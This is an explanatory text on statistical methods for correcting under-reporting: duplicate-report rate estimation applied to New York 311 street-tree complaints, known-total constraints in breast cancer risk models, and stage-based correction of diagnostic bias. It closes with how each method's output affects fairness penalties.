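New York's 311 line receives more than 3 million non-emergency complaints a year. When one neighbourhood complains less about dangerous trees, either its trees are in better condition or its residents are less likely to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate these explanations by using duplicate reports of the same problem. The first report shows that the problem exists, so the rate of further reports is evidence of how readily people call about it.

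If reports about an open incident arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the best estimate is

λ = number of reports after the first / time observed after the first report

added up over all incidents of the same kind. The average wait for a first report is then 1/λ. Suppose the city observes three fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods, from the first report until an inspector arrives. In the first neighbourhood it observes them for 4, 6 and 10 days and gets 1, 1 and 3 further reports. That is 5 reports in 20 days, or 0.25 a day, so a new fallen tree waits 4 days on average for its first report. In the second, it observes the trees for 10, 10 and 20 days and gets 4 further reports. The rate is 0.1 a day and the average wait is 10 days.

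The count must exclude the first report, since incidents without one never enter the data. Including it would raise the first neighbourhood's rate to 8/20, or 0.4. The stopping time also matters, because an analyst who stopped just before each second report would always count zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the formula remains valid when the stopping time depends on the reports received so far, so it can be used even if inspectors respond faster to trees with many complaints.

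Turning a waiting time into the reporting rate c also requires knowing how long an incident lasts if nobody reports it. If a fallen tree lies for T days before someone clears it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−λT). For T = 7, that chance is 83% in the first neighbourhood and 50% in the second, which gives correction factors of 1.2 and 2.0.

### What the New York data showed

The main data were 223,416 requests about street trees that residents made to the city's parks department between June 2017 and June 2020. The department marks duplicates only for requests it inspects, about 63% of the total. The researchers removed repeat calls by the same person where they could identify them, which left 81,638 incidents. They stopped observing each incident at the first inspection or work order, or after 100 days. They then used a regression to estimate how the reporting rate varied with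 the type of problem, the tree's condition and the place.

| Problem | Average wait in Manhattan | Average wait in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage, so reporting rates differ greatly between incidents of different severity. The method can estimate a separate rate for each type of incident if the records describe the type. Rates varied more between census tracts than between boroughs, with rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in Queens.

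Social differences were smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of white residents was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher, and the same increase in the share of Black residents with a rate about 4% lower. Reporting was also faster where income and university education were higher, but it had no clear relationship with poverty. A developer who used race or income as a proxy for reporting rates would miss most of the geographic variation. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 949,000 requests in Chicago, where the associations with population density and the share of Black residents had the same direction as in New York, but some others did not.

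The researchers tested the predicted waiting times against data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with the usual 200 or so, and the storm's arrival gave an approximate start time for each incident. When the researchers sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted wait, the groups' predicted and actual averages had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. This is not very surprising, because waiting times vary greatly by chance even when the rate is right, but it means the estimates are better suited to policy for an area than to decisions about a single tree.

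### When an incident begins and ends

The formula assumes that people report at the same rate before and after the first report. The rate could instead fall, if neighbours stop calling once they know that someone has complained, or rise, if a cracked branch looks more alarming by the day. To allow for incidents that attract only one call, the main model treats 66% of incidents as unable to produce a duplicate report. The evidence on waiting times therefore comes largely from the other third, although a version without this assumption gave similar results.

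The incident must also last for the whole period the city counts. Liu and colleagues note that community groups resolve many problems without the city knowing when. Suppose residents of the second neighbourhood cleared their three trees after a total of 20 days, but the city counted 40 days, up to when its inspectors arrived. The true reporting rate would be 4/20, or 0.2 a day, twice the estimate. The city would therefore underestimate how quickly residents report problems they also fix themselves.

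The method is unsuitable for most crimes against individuals. A burglary is over in minutes, and the people who could report it usually live together and talk to each other. Liu and colleagues exclude private incidents such as bed bugs for the second reason. They suggest the method could work for emergency calls about events with several independent witnesses, which might include street fights or gunfire.

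Heating failures are a harder case within the 311 system. Heating and hot water problems make up 35.9% of New York's complaints, according to *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which develops separate methods for estimating how many of these problems go unreported. City inspections offer little independent evidence because inspectors mostly visit buildings after a complaint.

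*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* uses reports from neighbouring areas to infer where reports are missing. Events such as floods cluster in space, so an area with no reports that is surrounded by flooded ones probably has unreported flooding. Like GROUD's assumption about neighbours' reporting rates, this inference can fail at the border between two very different districts.

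Where scheduled inspections exist, they avoid such assumptions. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* combined 9.6 million New York complaints from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspections, after removing inspections that a complaint had probably triggered. For rats, the researchers kept only inspections from weeks when officials had checked many buildings in the same tract. Predictions from both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the inspection ratings as predictions from complaints alone. Areas with worse conditions were also more likely to report a problem, and this same dependence on severity biases PURPLE's estimates. Older areas reported more in this study but less in the study of trees, so a correction by age for one kind of complaint may be wrong for another.

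### A known total as a constraint

Medical records often show who was tested, but not what a test would have found in everyone else. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, address this by requiring the model's average predicted risk, across tested and untested people together, to equal the known rate of disease in the population.

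Of the three methods, this one is the most similar to anchoring a crime model with a survey total, since both fix the overall number of events. The medical problem is easier because a hospital knows which patients it did not test, whereas the police do not know which households had an unreported burglary.

The researchers used data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested had a breast cancer diagnosis. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all women of this age. If u is the rate among untested women,

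0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × u = 2%

so u is about 1%. On these rounded figures, testing found roughly three quarters of the cancers, which implies a correction factor of 1.3. The estimate of u is sensitive to rounding: a rate of 2.5% among tested women would make it 1.5%, and a rate of 3.5% would make it 0.4%.

The model also estimates which untested women are at risk. It gives each woman a risk score based on seven recorded features plus an unrecorded part, such as symptoms that only her doctor saw. Her chance of a test depends on this score and on other influences, such as age limits for screening. These other influences could explain almost any pattern if they were unlimited, so Balachandar and colleagues add a second constraint that some features affect testing only through risk. They do not apply it to race, social circumstances, genetics or age, because access to care, missing genetic information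 and screening policy could affect testing directly.

Without the known total, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to medical evidence. British screening starts at around 50, so younger women who have a mammogram often have a particular reason for concern. The model applied their high risk to all young women. With the total set at 2%, it could no longer assign so much cancer to untested women, and the false trend disappeared.

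Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who attended a later follow-up visit, the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. This supports the model's ranking of women by risk, but it cannot confirm the overall cancer rate among untested women. Both follow-up rates are above the 1% implied for untested women during the original ten years, probably because the women were older at follow-up and those who returned may have differed from those who did not.

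The total itself needs checking. Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one quantity never makes estimates of the others less precise on average, but that doesn't help if the fixed value is wrong. Cancer statistics count diagnoses, so they miss undiagnosed cancers, and volunteers for a health study may differ from the population. A victimisation survey at least includes questions about events that officials never learned of.

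A single disease total, like a combined survey total for two districts, does not fully determine how the groups compare, so the answer depends on the model's assumptions about testing.

### Using the stage of disease, and a warning from heart tests

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) study diseases that get steadily worse if untreated. If doctors find more late-stage disease among patients in one group, they are probably testing that group less at an early stage.

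In their simulation, a patient with early disease has a 10% chance of being tested in each period in the well-monitored group and 5% in the other. Patients who go undetected in a period have a 10% chance of progressing to late disease. With enough time, doctors would catch about 53% of cases early in the first group and 34% in the second, so the stage of disease reflects the difference in testing. The researchers use the stage to estimate who in the second group would have been diagnosed at the first group's testing rate, then train a model on those estimates.

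For the less-tested group, the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.34 to 1.02, where 1 means the two are equal. In British records of chronic kidney disease, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01 for patients without diabetes, whom doctors test much less often than diabetic patients. The kidney result is weaker evidence because nobody observed how many diagnoses additional testing would have produced.

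The method assumes that the disease progresses equally fast in both groups. If the chance of progression were 13% in the less-tested group, doctors would catch only 29% of its cases early, and someone who assumed 10% would put its testing rate at 3.9% instead of 5%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also simulated unequal progression and found that their model still predicted better than an uncorrected one.

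*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a failure that occurs when doctors use information the model lacks. The model predicts heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose that among patients with a normal recording, doctors test only the one in ten who look seriously ill, and find disease in 30% of those tested. If 2% of the untested patients also have it, the true risk with a normal recording is 4.8%, but a model trained on tested patients will estimate it at 30%. Knowing the total number of cases would reveal the error, but multiplying the number of cases by a correction factor would make it worse.

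### An absolute rate, a ratio or a ranking

The methods do not all estimate the same quantity, so they are not interchangeable when a developer adds a fairness penalty.

| Method | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PURPLE | Ratio of true rates between groups, and a ranking of individuals | The same symptoms mean the same risk, and recording is constant within a group |
| Duplicate reports | Reports per day about an open incident | A constant rate while the incident lasts, and a known end |
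| Known total | Absolute risk | The total is right, and so is the model of who gets tested |
| Stage at diagnosis | Risk of diagnosis under the best-tested group's testing rate | Equal progression in all groups |

A ranking is enough to choose the hundred patients or households most in need of help. A ratio is enough to divide a fixed budget between groups, because only their relative need matters. A ratio can also be enough for an equalised odds penalty, but only if the true rates are equal. In the first burglary example, both districts had a true rate of 20%. A developer who knew that the rates were equal but estimated them at 15% would calculate a false positive rate of 0.135 in each, which is too high but does not create a false gap between the districts.

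If the true burglary rate is 40% in district B and 20% in district A, the level of the developer's estimates matters as well as their ratio. Suppose the same classifier has a true false positive rate of 0.10 in both districts, and the developer knows that B's burglary rate is twice A's but estimates the rates at 30% and 15%. The developer would then calculate false positive rates of 0.186 in B and 0.135 in A, and an equalised odds penalty would act on a gap of five percentage points that does not exist.

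A reporting rate expressed as a multiple of the average can be converted to an actual rate if the average is known. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which studies reports of harm from the public, shows how. Suppose people who suffer a harm report at 5 times the average rate for the whole population, and people who do not suffer it report, mistakenly or falsely, at half the average rate. If these multiples are the same in every group, a group that reports 20% more than average must have a rate of harm at least 4.4 percentage points higher than some other group. The city can count how often the whole population reports, so anyone who knows these multiples can already calculate the reporting rate among victims.

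A developer can also combine two of the methods. In the partner violence example, PURPLE gives a ratio of 1.95 between groups B and A. If a reliable outside source puts the combined total at 1,120 cases, 740 must be in B and 380 in A. Dividing each group's recorded cases by its total gives diagnosis rates of 25% and 50%, which neither PURPLE nor the combined total could have provided alone.
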